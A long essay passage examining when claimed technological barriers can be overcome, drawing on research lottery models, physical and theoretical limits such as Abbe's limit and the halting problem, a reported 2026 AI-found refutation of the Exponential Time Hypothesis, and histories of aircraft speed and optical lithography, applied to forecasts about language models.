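Jones treats every recipe as an independent draw, although recipes that share most of their ingredients presumably have similar value. He expects his result to hold if this similarity fades quickly from one recipe to another, but leaves the question to later work. The result would not hold under some kinds of similarity. Combining ingredients helps only if they can do something together that none of them does alone. If a recipe is only as good as the average of its ingredients, the best recipe is the best single ingredient on its own, so 29 ingredients give 29 draws instead of 537 million. Under a unit exponential tail, the typical record would then be 3.4 instead of 20.

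The models also assume that the distribution never changes. To keep his model simple, Kortum did not let discoveries improve later draws, but he suggested that future work could let general knowledge shift the distribution. Jones defends the assumption by defining the distribution over all technologies that could ever exist. He argues that the smartphone had to wait for the telephone and the semiconductor because they were among its ingredients, while the set of possible technologies stayed the same throughout. If the distribution does shift outward, it may raise any ceiling, but the ceiling may itself level off below the barrier.

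Even if the distribution is fixed, nobody has observed the part of its tail that determines whether the barrier can fall. Suppose the tail follows the unit exponential up to 15 and then stops, because nothing better is physically possible. After 22,000 draws, the record will be about 10, just as it would be if the tail went on forever. Even with the endless tail, the chance that any of those draws exceeded 15 is only about 0.7%. The results will therefore almost certainly look the same whether the barrier at 20 is bound to fall or can never fall. More draws would settle the question very slowly, so finding out sooner requires a theory of why good techniques are rare.

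The remaining assumption is that researchers keep searching on a sufficient scale. A hundred ingredients allow about 10^30 recipes, far more than anyone could test one by one. Weitzman concluded that potential ideas are so abundant that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to process them. If researchers can test only a fixed number of recipes a year, the record under an exponential tail again grows with the logarithm of time. Jones replies that people can discard most bad combinations at a glance, just as chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play. This is plausible where a good theory or a quick test exists, but less convincing for drugs. Laboratories may screen millions of molecules to find a few worth developing, as Teng describes.

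The number of people searching may also shrink. In high-income countries, women have fewer than two children on average, and *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) considers what would happen if the world's population declined. In standard growth models, living standards would stagnate instead of growing exponentially, because a shrinking population limits the total number of draws. If researchers make 1,000 draws this year and 2% fewer in each later year, they will make 50,000 draws in total. Under a unit exponential tail, the record will typically stop near 10.8, and a barrier at 20 will have about one chance in 10,000 of ever falling. That barrier will probably stand forever, even though no law of nature rules out crossing it and work on it never formally ends. The number of draws also shrinks if the budget is fixed and each draw costs more over time.

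### The missing premise

Step 2 of the argument is that the level will keep rising. The conclusion requires a stronger premise, that future gains will add up to more than the distance from today's level to the barrier. The level can have a ceiling, as long as the ceiling is above the barrier. For a barrier that would fall to a single breakthrough, the premise is that the yearly chances of that breakthrough, each conditional on the barrier still standing, sum to infinity. A large finite sum is enough to make the barrier's fall highly probable. If the chances sum to 5, the barrier has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving.

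For a level that never falls, the premise about gains is equivalent to the conclusion that the level will pass the barrier. Past improvement alone cannot establish the premise, because a tail that stops short of the barrier can produce the same record as one that extends past it. The defender needs evidence that something beyond the barrier is possible, and Harris has such evidence for human-level intelligence, because brains exist. The defender also needs reason to think that the search has a chance of finding it, that this chance will not shrink too fast, and that people will keep searching long enough. If the claim comes with a date, the gains have to add up to the required distance by then.

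## What kind of barrier is being claimed

Whether a capability barrier can be overcome depends on the reason for it. People who say that a technology will never do something may be relying on a law of nature, a proved theorem, an unproved assumption, or the cost of the attempt. No amount of effort can overcome a law of nature or a theorem, though either may rule out less than people think. An assumption can suddenly turn out to be false, and a cost barrier lasts until the price drops or somebody agrees to pay it.

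### Physical limits and their conditions

The speed of light in a vacuum, 299,792,458 metres per second, is a ceiling in the strict sense. Anything with mass needs more and more energy for each further gain in speed, and would need an infinite amount to reach the speed of light. In 2011 CERN's collider gave each proton 3.5 teraelectronvolts of energy, which left it about 11 m/s slower than light. By 2022 the energy had nearly doubled, to 6.8 teraelectronvolts, and the protons were still about 3 m/s slower than light. Better accelerators will keep setting speed records, but they could reach the limit only if the theory of relativity were wrong.

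Many other limits in physics follow from a law of nature together with a description of a particular device. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe worked out that a microscope cannot separate two points that are closer together than about

d = λ / (2 × NA)

λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With green light of 500 nanometres and an excellent lens (an NA of 1.4), d is about 180 nanometres, which is larger than most viruses.

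Abbe's limit applies to a fluorescence microscope if everything inside the blurred spot glows at the same time. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a way to change that condition. One laser beam makes the dye molecules in a sample glow, and a second, ring-shaped beam switches off those around the edge of the spot, so that only the ones in the middle still give off light. The limit becomes

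d = λ / (2 × NA × √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the strength of the ring-shaped beam and Iₛ is roughly the strength that switches off half the molecules. If I is 99 times Iₛ, the square root is 10, and the microscope can separate points 18 nanometres apart. Eric Betzig got past the limit differently, by lighting up a few molecules at a time and computing the centre of each blurred spot. He and Hell shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with William Moerner. Light still spreads exactly as Abbe calculated. A biologist who said in 1990 that no ordinary lens would focus light much more tightly was right, but one who concluded that light microscopes would never show finer detail was wrong.

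Solar cells have a similar limit, which William Shockley and Hans Queisser derived in 1961 for a cell with a single light-absorbing junction. Photons with too little energy pass through such a cell, and photons with more than enough lose the excess as heat. Even the best possible material can therefore turn only about 33.7% of ordinary sunlight into electricity. Engineers got around this by stacking two materials, so that the upper one absorbs the high-energy photons and the lower one absorbs many of the rest. In April 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reported an efficiency of 34.85% for a stacked cell. Even infinitely many layers, however, would convert at most about 68% of ordinary sunlight, or about 87% if mirrors and lenses concentrated the light as much as physics allows.

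Anyone who cites a physical limit therefore has to show that the task requires the conditions that the limit assumes. The light-speed limit applies to travel to another star because any traveller has mass. But the efficiency limit for single-junction solar cells doesn't apply to all household solar panels, because panels can have more than one junction.

### From achievable to achieved

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch turned the idea that only laws of nature set final limits into a general principle. He argued that the laws of nature either forbid a physical transformation or leave it "achievable, given the right knowledge". Suppose that a transformation broke no law, but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. That would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and this one's would be a law of nature or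 a consequence of one. A law would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that it broke none.

The argument assumes that every regularity in nature has an explanation, which is a philosophical commitment and not a finding of physics. It also stretches "law" to cover whatever explains a permanent failure. If both points are granted, the principle is plausible, and it is a good reply to someone who calls a feat impossible but cannot name anything that prevents it.

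Deutsch's principle is less useful for forecasting because he applies it to transformations under stated conditions, including a given amount of time and resources. Sending a probe to the nearest star within a century and sending one within a year are therefore different transformations, and the laws of physics forbid the second because the star is more than four light years away. A cure for a disease may likewise be achievable in general but not by 2035 on the present budget.

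"Achievable" also means only that the right knowledge would be enough. Somebody still has to look for it and find it before the search ends. If even an endless effort never reached some physically possible capability, that would refute Bostrom's completion conjecture but not Deutsch's principle. In the lottery models of research, the principle guarantees that some technique lies beyond the barrier, but it does not specify how rare that technique is or how many draws people will make.

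Deutsch argues that most past societies were static because they suppressed new ideas, and that open-ended progress began in ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence but then died out. He also denies that anyone can predict the future growth of knowledge. The philosopher Karl Popper had argued that a person could not predict the content of a discovery without already having made it. Deutsch calls attempts to know what nobody can yet know "prophecy", and he objects to pessimistic prophecy as much as to optimistic prophecy.

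Given his denial, his principle cannot be used to set a date. Some technology forecasts can still succeed, because people can sometimes predict how well a device will perform without knowing which discovery will make that possible. Chip makers, for example, planned for denser chips years before they knew how to make them.

Deutsch's own views on AI show how different the two questions are. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that a machine with general intelligence must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. He also wrote in the essay that the field had made no progress towards such a machine in six decades. The principle convinced him that the machine was possible, but it didn't help him predict what language models would be doing 14 years later.

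### What a theorem covers

A mathematical proof is an even firmer barrier than a law of nature, because no experiment can overturn it. The best-known limit of this kind on computers is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, that takes the text of any program as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If it would stop, D runs forever, and if it wouldn't, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

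Turing's theorem rules out only a method that correctly determines, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Faster chips and better AI make no difference to this result, but people can change the task. Software engineers have tools that prove that many useful programs stop.

The same distinction matters for a limit on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, and each layer processes all the words at once. A longer input increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a fixed-depth circuit can do anything such a network can do in one pass, provided the network stores its numbers with limited precision.

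Fixed-depth circuits can add, multiply and sort, but they probably cannot carry out some long computations in which each step depends on the one before. One example is finding the final order of five objects in a row after a thousand instructions, each of which rearranges all five. A person can do this by making the rearrangements one at a time. A network with a hundred layers has only a hundred rounds of work, and any fixed number of rounds is probably too few if the list of instructions is long enough. This limit depends on a conjecture about circuits that computer scientists widely accept, which is that the class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

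The limit applies to a single pass, but a language model makes a new pass for each word or word fragment it produces. If it writes down the order of the objects after each rearrangement, each pass has only one easy step to do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much written steps help an idealised transformer. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the network gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the network can do the rearrangement task and others like it. If it can be any polynomial in the length, such as the square or cube, the network can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

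So the theorem about a single pass is still true, but it no longer limits what users can get from the model. Carlini made the same point informally in 2025. He added that a model can handle only so much text at once, but that an ordinary computer also has finite memory and nobody considers this a serious objection to computers. Merrill and Sabharwal's results show that suitable settings of the network exist, but not that training will produce a network that uses its written steps well.

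### Is human-like AI provably out of reach?

A theorem about AI applies only to what its definitions cover. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) includes an argument that AI systems are unexplainable, which depends on treating an explanation as a proof. The most ambitious recent claim of this type is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They announced a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the work required would grow infeasibly fast as the problem gets larger. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

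Their proof imagines an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. From these she has to find a program of limited size that picks a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random choice would. The proof connects her task to a known hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either some short program labels every input correctly or no short program does better than tossing a coin. The problem is to tell which is the case. A fast method for the engineer's task would settle it: run the method on the examples, and see whether the program it finds beats a coin. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, the engineer's task must be too. (This intractability is itself conditional, because it assumes that a large family of hard problems has no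 fast solution.)

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof switches between two meanings of "examples". The informal argument is about examples of human behaviour, but the formal proof allows examples from any source that a computer can efficiently sample, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players, for example, nearly always follow the rules. A method that learns from human examples might therefore fail completely on scrambled ones, in which case it would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance.

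Guerzhoy also showed that the argument would rule out tasks that computers can already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the proof would work equally well if one replaced "human-like AI" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled images. Computers have been able to do that since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

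This reply defeats the proof as it stands. Van Rooij and colleagues showed only that no efficient method can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists already knew. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this particular source is hard to learn from. They would also have to account for real learning systems' built-in preferences for certain patterns, since those preferences may happen to suit the task. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

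### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem is hard. Instead, they usually assume that one problem is hard and then show that many others must be hard too. For 27 years, one of their favourite assumptions was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999.

One claimed barrier concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for up to three of the switches and requires at least one of them to be in its named position. The problem is to tell whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods take about 2^(cn) steps, with c below 1. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a randomized method with c of about 0.415. Twenty years later, the best randomized method had only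 lowered c to about 0.386.

ETH was the assumption that c cannot be reduced below some positive constant. Two decades of small gains were as consistent with that assumption as with its opposite.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that there is no floor. Their AI models had found the proofs independently on the same day, 16 October, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, and both companies had checked them in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms need about

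2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

steps, where the O hides a constant factor. In place of a fixed c, the exponent has the factor log log n / √log n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It does so very slowly. Apart from the hidden constant, and with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

ETH was an unproven conjecture, so no theorem had to be overturned. Ryan Williams of MIT had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated, in an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Other researchers had built much of their work on it. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

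The damage may be smaller than that, because most of the old results survive with a slightly smaller exponent under an older and weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to this assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It excludes only much faster algorithms, such as one that solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.99) steps, and the new algorithms are slower than that when n is large. For example, under ETH, no algorithm could find a route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once using substantially fewer than 2^(√n) computational steps, and under the older hypothesis, none can do so in 2^(n^0.49) steps. Researchers lose the finest distinctions, such as whether a problem takes 2^k or 2^(k log k) steps.

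Brunner and her or his fellow authors also list even weaker assumptions to fall back on if this one fails.

The last step on that list is P = NP, after which they would study how large the polynomial is. This retreat is legitimate because each hypothesis specifies in advance which algorithm would refute it.

Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, showed that the new algorithms' saving carries over from 3-SAT to every task that an idealised computer could do by guessing an answer and then checking it. But the gain is too small to help with some problems, such as those whose solution must be a connected piece of a network (*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, 2026). The natural way to express connectedness in a logical formula takes about n × log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the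 gain from dividing by √log n.

Whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time, known as P versus NP, remains an open question. The new algorithms are much too slow to settle it. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no, but that is an unproved assumption, as ETH was, and an algorithm could refute it too. No algorithm could refute Turing's theorem, so the halting problem remains unsolvable.

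### When the cost remains

The refutation of ETH removed a barrier in theory without making any practical computation faster. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a 3-SAT problem has to be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. The first estimate was 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, and improvements to the algorithm lowered it to about 2^(8.6 billion). The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. The paper also shows that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can gain anything on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. A practical gain would therefore require a different kind of construction rather than careful tuning of this one.

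Cheaper computing moves a cost barrier by an amount that depends on how fast the cost grows with the difficulty of the task. If the cost grows with the cube of the problem's size, computers that are a thousand times cheaper can handle problems ten times as large for the same money. If the cost grows like 2^(0.386n), where n is the number of variables, as with the best of the older methods for 3-SAT, the same computers can handle only about 26 more variables. In that case, an exponential fall in the price of computing increases the number of variables only linearly.

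These guarantees apply to the hardest cases, and the cases people care about may be much easier. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve logical formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas have a structure that their software can exploit. A cost barrier can fall because computing gets cheaper, because somebody finds a better method for the cases that matter, or because the result becomes valuable enough to justify the expense.

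### Language models and the burden of proof

People who say that language models will never do something can rarely cite a law or theorem that rules it out. Carlini used the example of trying to reach the Moon by building taller towers and then hot-air balloons. Each attempt gets higher than the last, but physical laws prevent any of them from getting there. "No such physical law exists for LLMs," he wrote. Physics does limit every computer, since signals cannot travel faster than light and memory is finite, but the same limits apply to human brains.

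According to Carlini, critics name lines that they expect models not to cross. He listed several, including learning a new game from its rules alone, producing work better than the training data, and reasoning for more than a fixed number of steps. He considered all three partly refuted by March 2025. He thought generating new knowledge might be the last real barrier, but models have since crossed that one too, with the refutation of ETH among other results. Carlini had drawn such a line himself around 2021, when he was convinced that a system trained to predict the next word would never write more than a few coherent paragraphs. He asks anyone who still believes in a fundamental limit to name a specific line now and to admit the mistake if a model crosses it.

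He then argues against himself. If he claimed that someone could build a magic box that does everything people can do, only better, he would have to show that this was possible, and could not just answer that nobody had proved it impossible. Overcoming a few barriers does not show that there are no harder ones ahead, and he mentions several possible ones, from a shortage of training data to a hard limit on what this type of network can do.

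But Carlini is not sure that this reply settles the matter either. Once someone has shown that a trend holds over a millionfold increase in scale, and predicts that it will hold for another thousandfold, perhaps the burden is on the doubter to explain why it would stop. He still expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth, but has no idea what it will be.

Both sides of his argument are sound because they answer different claims. Someone who says "never" needs a law or theorem that covers the task, and nobody has produced one for language models. But the lack of a proof is not evidence for "soon". ETH was unproven and turned out to be false, but P ≠ NP, which is also unproven, may well be true. The case for "soon" has to come from the trend itself. A record of millionfold improvement is real evidence for the next step, though weaker evidence for each step after that.

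## What happens when one method reaches its limit

A long technological trend usually spans several methods. Each method tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then more and more slowly as it nears its limit. If engineers have a better method ready by then, they switch to it and the best available performance keeps rising. The trend can therefore continue past the limit of any one method, but only while new ones keep arriving.

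### A trend made of S-curves

Suppose that three methods have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000 on some scale of performance, and that they reach half their ceilings in years 10, 20 and 30. In year t, a method with ceiling C that is halfway there in year m stands at

C / (1 + 2^(m − t))

While it is young, it doubles every year.

| Year | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
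| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | under 0.01 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.7 | 3 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 97 | 30 | 97 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 970 | 970 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 999 | 999 |

From year 10 to year 30, the best level grows tenfold every decade, or about 26% a year. On a logarithmic chart, this growth looks like a slightly wavy straight line, even though each method's own curve flattens.

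If a fourth method with a ceiling of 10,000 arrives on the same schedule, the level passes 1,000 in year 37 and reaches 5,000 in year 40. If there is no fourth method, the level stays just under 1,000 forever. The best level is the same in both cases through year 36, so nobody could tell them apart before then by studying the trend. Visiting the laboratories would be more useful, because in year 30 the fourth method would already exist as a prototype at a level of about 10, which is a fiftieth of the level in use but doubling every year.

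Even an endless supply of new methods does not guarantee unbounded growth, because each may raise the ceiling by a smaller factor than the last. If the second ceiling is 10 times the first, the third √10 times the second, the fourth 10^(1/4) times the third and so on, the ceilings approach 100 times the first and never pass it.

### Fifty years without a new jet speed record

The aircraft speed record followed this pattern for seventy years and then stopped rising. Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official record in Paris in 1906, at 41 km/h. By April 1939 the German pilot Fritz Wendel had reached 755 km/h in a piston-engined propeller aeroplane.

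The propeller was close to its limit when Wendel flew at 210 metres per second. A propeller's tips spin as they move forward, so they reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does. At Wendel's speed, tips spinning at 270 m/s move through the air at √(210² + 270²), or 342 m/s, which is about the speed of sound at sea level. Shock waves then form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power. Enthusiasts have kept tuning piston aircraft, and in 2017 one of these aircraft flew at 855 km/h, 13% faster than Wendel had flown 78 years earlier.

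Jet engines don't need a propeller. A British Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h in 1945, and an American Lockheed YF-12A flew at 3,332 km/h in 1965. On 28 July 1976, a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird spy plane reached 3,530 km/h, which is still the record for a crewed jet. If the record had kept growing at its average rate from 1906 to 1976, about 6.6% a year, it would now be about 88,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity.

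The main technical difficulty at such speeds is heat. When a fast aircraft stops the air in front of it, the air's absolute temperature rises by a factor of about 1 + 0.2M², where M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High-altitude air starts at about −56 °C and reaches about 117 °C at twice the speed of sound, about 420 °C at the Blackbird's record speed, and roughly 1,500 °C at six times the speed of sound. Each step up in speed therefore requires more exotic materials.

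In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in the air speed record. He thinks the last one reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and that nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop a better one. The lack of will explains more than the technical limit. Pete Knight had already flown the rocket-powered X-15 at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and in 2004 NASA's small uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h with an engine that burned its fuel with oxygen from the surrounding air. Engineers had a prototype of the next method, but no customer wanted a crewed version enough to pay for it.

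### Concorde and the value of three hours

Demand mattered even more for airliners. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski told their history in *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), a talk to designers. Airliners flew at about 170 km/h in the 1920s, 333 km/h in the 1930s, 480 km/h in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 km/h by the end of the 1950s. Boeing's ambitious engineers then joined its supersonic project, the 2707, which was to fly at about 2,900 km/h. Boeing meant the 747 as a stopgap, and gave it a hump to make freight easy to load once supersonic aircraft had taken its passengers.

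The 2707 project ended in 1971, partly because of design problems and sonic booms, according to the website Make Tech Easier. Today's airliners cruise at around 900 km/h, slightly slower than the first generation of Boeing jets.

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976, but only the two countries' national airlines ever bought it. In July 2000 a Concorde crashed near Paris and killed 113 people, and demand for air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001. Air France and British Airways retired the aircraft in 2003, citing low passenger numbers and rising maintenance costs, and no supersonic airliner has been in commercial service since.

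Cegłowski says that the technology behind supersonic airliners worked. In his account, they failed because they were expensive to design and run, noisy, and damaging to the ozone layer, and above all because ordinary jets were good enough. Few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours when they could do it in six. The arithmetic supports him, because each doubling of speed saves passengers less time than the last. The first doubling cuts three hours from a six-hour flight, the second cuts another hour and a half, and no speed can save more than six hours.

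A plateau in performance can therefore reflect a technical limit or a lack of demand. Piston aircraft stopped getting much faster although people kept trying, which is good evidence of a technical limit. Airliners stopped getting faster because customers would not pay for the faster aircraft engineers had already built. Their plateau is not evidence about what is possible, and it could end if someone made supersonic flight cheap and quiet.

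Cegłowski used the story to predict that the internet of 2060 would look recognizably like that of 2014. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, thinks the talk has not held up perfectly but asks whether language models might level off as airliners did. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training the leading models rises about fivefold a year, while the computing power needed for any given level of performance halves about every eight months. On those figures, if this year's best model costs $1 billion to train, next year's will cost $5 billion, but a company could match this year's for about $350 million. Raffel doubts that anyone asking for a taco recipe needs a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. Users satisfied with the present level of performance have less and less reason to pay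 for the leading models.

Raffel is probably right about recipes. But a faster aircraft only does the same job sooner, whereas a more capable model can do jobs that a weaker one cannot. A few customers with such jobs may be enough to pay for the next model, just as a single government paid for the Blackbird. Raffel's argument is also about willingness to pay, so it gives no technical reason for models to stop improving.

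### Why optical lithography outlived its predicted limits

Engineers can also announce a ceiling that is nowhere near. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line they can print is about

R = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ and NA are the wavelength and the numerical aperture, as in Abbe's limit for microscopes, and k₁ depends on the coating and the rest of the process.

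Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, compared the industry's predictions with its results and drew on interviews with more than a hundred people. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1 and NA to be at most 0.167, and doubted that anyone could use wavelengths much below 240 nanometres. Those values give a limit of 1.44 micrometres. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over because both have far shorter wavelengths.

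The value of 0.167 depended on what chip makers wanted as well as on the physics of lenses, though it seemed to be a fact about lenses alone. A lens gives a sharp image only within a certain distance above and below the wafer's surface, about 0.5 × λ / NA². Chip makers wanted this depth of focus to be three times R, or 3 × λ / NA, to leave room for error. Setting the two expressions equal gives an NA of 0.167 at any wavelength. During the 1980s chip makers learned to work so precisely that a depth of focus equal to R was enough, which allows an NA of 0.5 by the same calculation.

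The other assumptions were also wrong. The experts had based their figure on machines that focused light with mirrors, whose NA is hard to increase. Manufacturers switched to glass lenses, and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, made better ones than Western experts had thought possible. Improved coatings and process control brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research. With an NA of 0.5 and a k₁ of 0.5, the limit at 240 nanometres is 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original prediction.

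The formula was correct, but the engineers put in the values they were used to and wrongly treated them as permanent. Henderson's explanation is that people who spend years refining one design stop noticing what they assume about its parts and users.

When she wrote, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years, but they were wrong again. Griff Resor, writing in the trade press, recalled a later roadmap that predicted the end of optical lithography before features reached 0.10 micrometres, and said that the prediction did not last long. According to the industry blog SemiWiki, optical machines later printed chips of the 14-nanometre generation. That name is a label, and the finest lines the machines print in a single exposure are about 38 nanometres wide. A successor, extreme ultraviolet light, took over the finest layers only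 from about 2019. Optical lithography did have a limit, but it was nearly forty times finer than experts had calculated in 1977.

Optical lithography's rivals could make narrower lines, which was the measure everyone watched. Pease notes that researchers made lines narrower than 100 nanometres with electron beams in 1960, yet neither electron beams nor X-rays displaced optical machines. Electron beams were too slow for mass production. X-ray lithography needed fragile masks and very expensive sources, and IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on it. A successor has to be good enough on every measure that matters to the customer, so a promising prototype may never take over.

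Henderson also warns that hindsight can mislead. If X-ray machines had arrived on time, historians would have concluded that the wavelength of light had set a natural limit, and nobody would have learned how much further optics could go. Predicting a limit can also make it come true by diverting money to rival technologies. Henderson studied this case because the technology had outlived the forecasts, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail, and piston aircraft did stop improving roughly where the physics of propellers suggested they would. The case does show that forecasters can start from a correct law of nature and still get the limit badly wrong, and that their assumptions about parts and users are the place to look for the error.

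### The first-step fallacy

The methods discussed so far all made progress along one scale, such as speed or line width. A more serious worry is that success with one method may bring people no closer to the goal. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused optimistic AI researchers of a "first step fallacy", a phrase the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up. Dreyfus pointed out in 2012 that calling an achievement a first step already assumes that there is a successful last one, when early progress is no reason to think that continuing the same way will reach the goal.

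*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon". A monkey at the top of a 20-metre tree is about 20 metres closer to the Moon, but climbing trees cannot cover the remaining 384,000 km.

Mitchell, a computer scientist, applies the fallacy to the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. She also describes the expert systems that companies built in the 1980s from rules written by human specialists. These systems failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense they had never written down. Dreyfus had named common sense as the obstacle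 AI researchers kept running into.

The fallacy is a real error, but pointing it out does not show that a path fails. The monkey's case is hopeless because we know independently that trees have tops. For a language model, the critic has to identify the equivalent limit. Mitchell treated it as an open question whether bigger networks and more training data could produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. In the five years since, any such limit has come to look much further away. Later language models write software, and in October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic found the proofs that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

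In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a different argument against the idea of a continuum. He says that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no human could do. He expects AI to produce many kinds of minds that differ from ours, none of them better at everything. As an analogy, he notes that machines collectively beat people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

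This is a good objection to Harris's single spectrum of intelligence, but a weaker one to claims about particular barriers. Proving a given theorem or running a company at a profit is a definite task, whether or not intelligence has a single scale. A machine could also surpass people on every dimension they care about without anyone combining those dimensions into one number. Kelly thinks this will not happen, citing an engineer's rule that a general-purpose device always performs worse than specialized ones. Language models have weakened that argument, since a single model now translates, programs and proves theorems, often better than earlier specialized software.

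### How one method helps to build the next

Engineers often get something useful from a method that has reached its limit, because it can supply tools, knowledge and money for the next one. The first jets used wings, control surfaces and runways that engineers had developed for propeller aircraft. Even a method that fails may help. Electron beams never became the standard way to print chips, but manufacturers adopted them to make the masks for optical machines.

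AI has an unusual advantage here because its products can do some of the research. In lottery models of innovation, this means more draws per year, so discoveries come sooner, but it does not raise any ceiling on what can be discovered.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argued in May 2026 that the next method may be close in any case. He was responding to people who say that language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. He questions how big that change would have to be. Today's models developed from neural networks in the 1950s through multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in about 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun reject language models but still expect the first AGI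 to use deep learning, so the method they are waiting for would be fairly similar to the present one.

Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases of ignorance, by which we expect something to last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a wait that has lasted T years will end within another x years with probability x / (T + x). The transformer was nine years old, so there was an even chance of an equally important invention within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, then 16 years old, the 25% point was about five years away. People who expect language models to be enough often name similar dates.

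Alexander's own list gives a reason for caution, since 43 years passed between multilayer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of a successor by 1985, 25 years before one arrived. The rule also gave a 21% chance of waiting until at least 2010, so the delay doesn't contradict it, but it shows how wide the range is. Alexander also assumes that one such invention would be enough, and his list includes only inventions that led to further progress.

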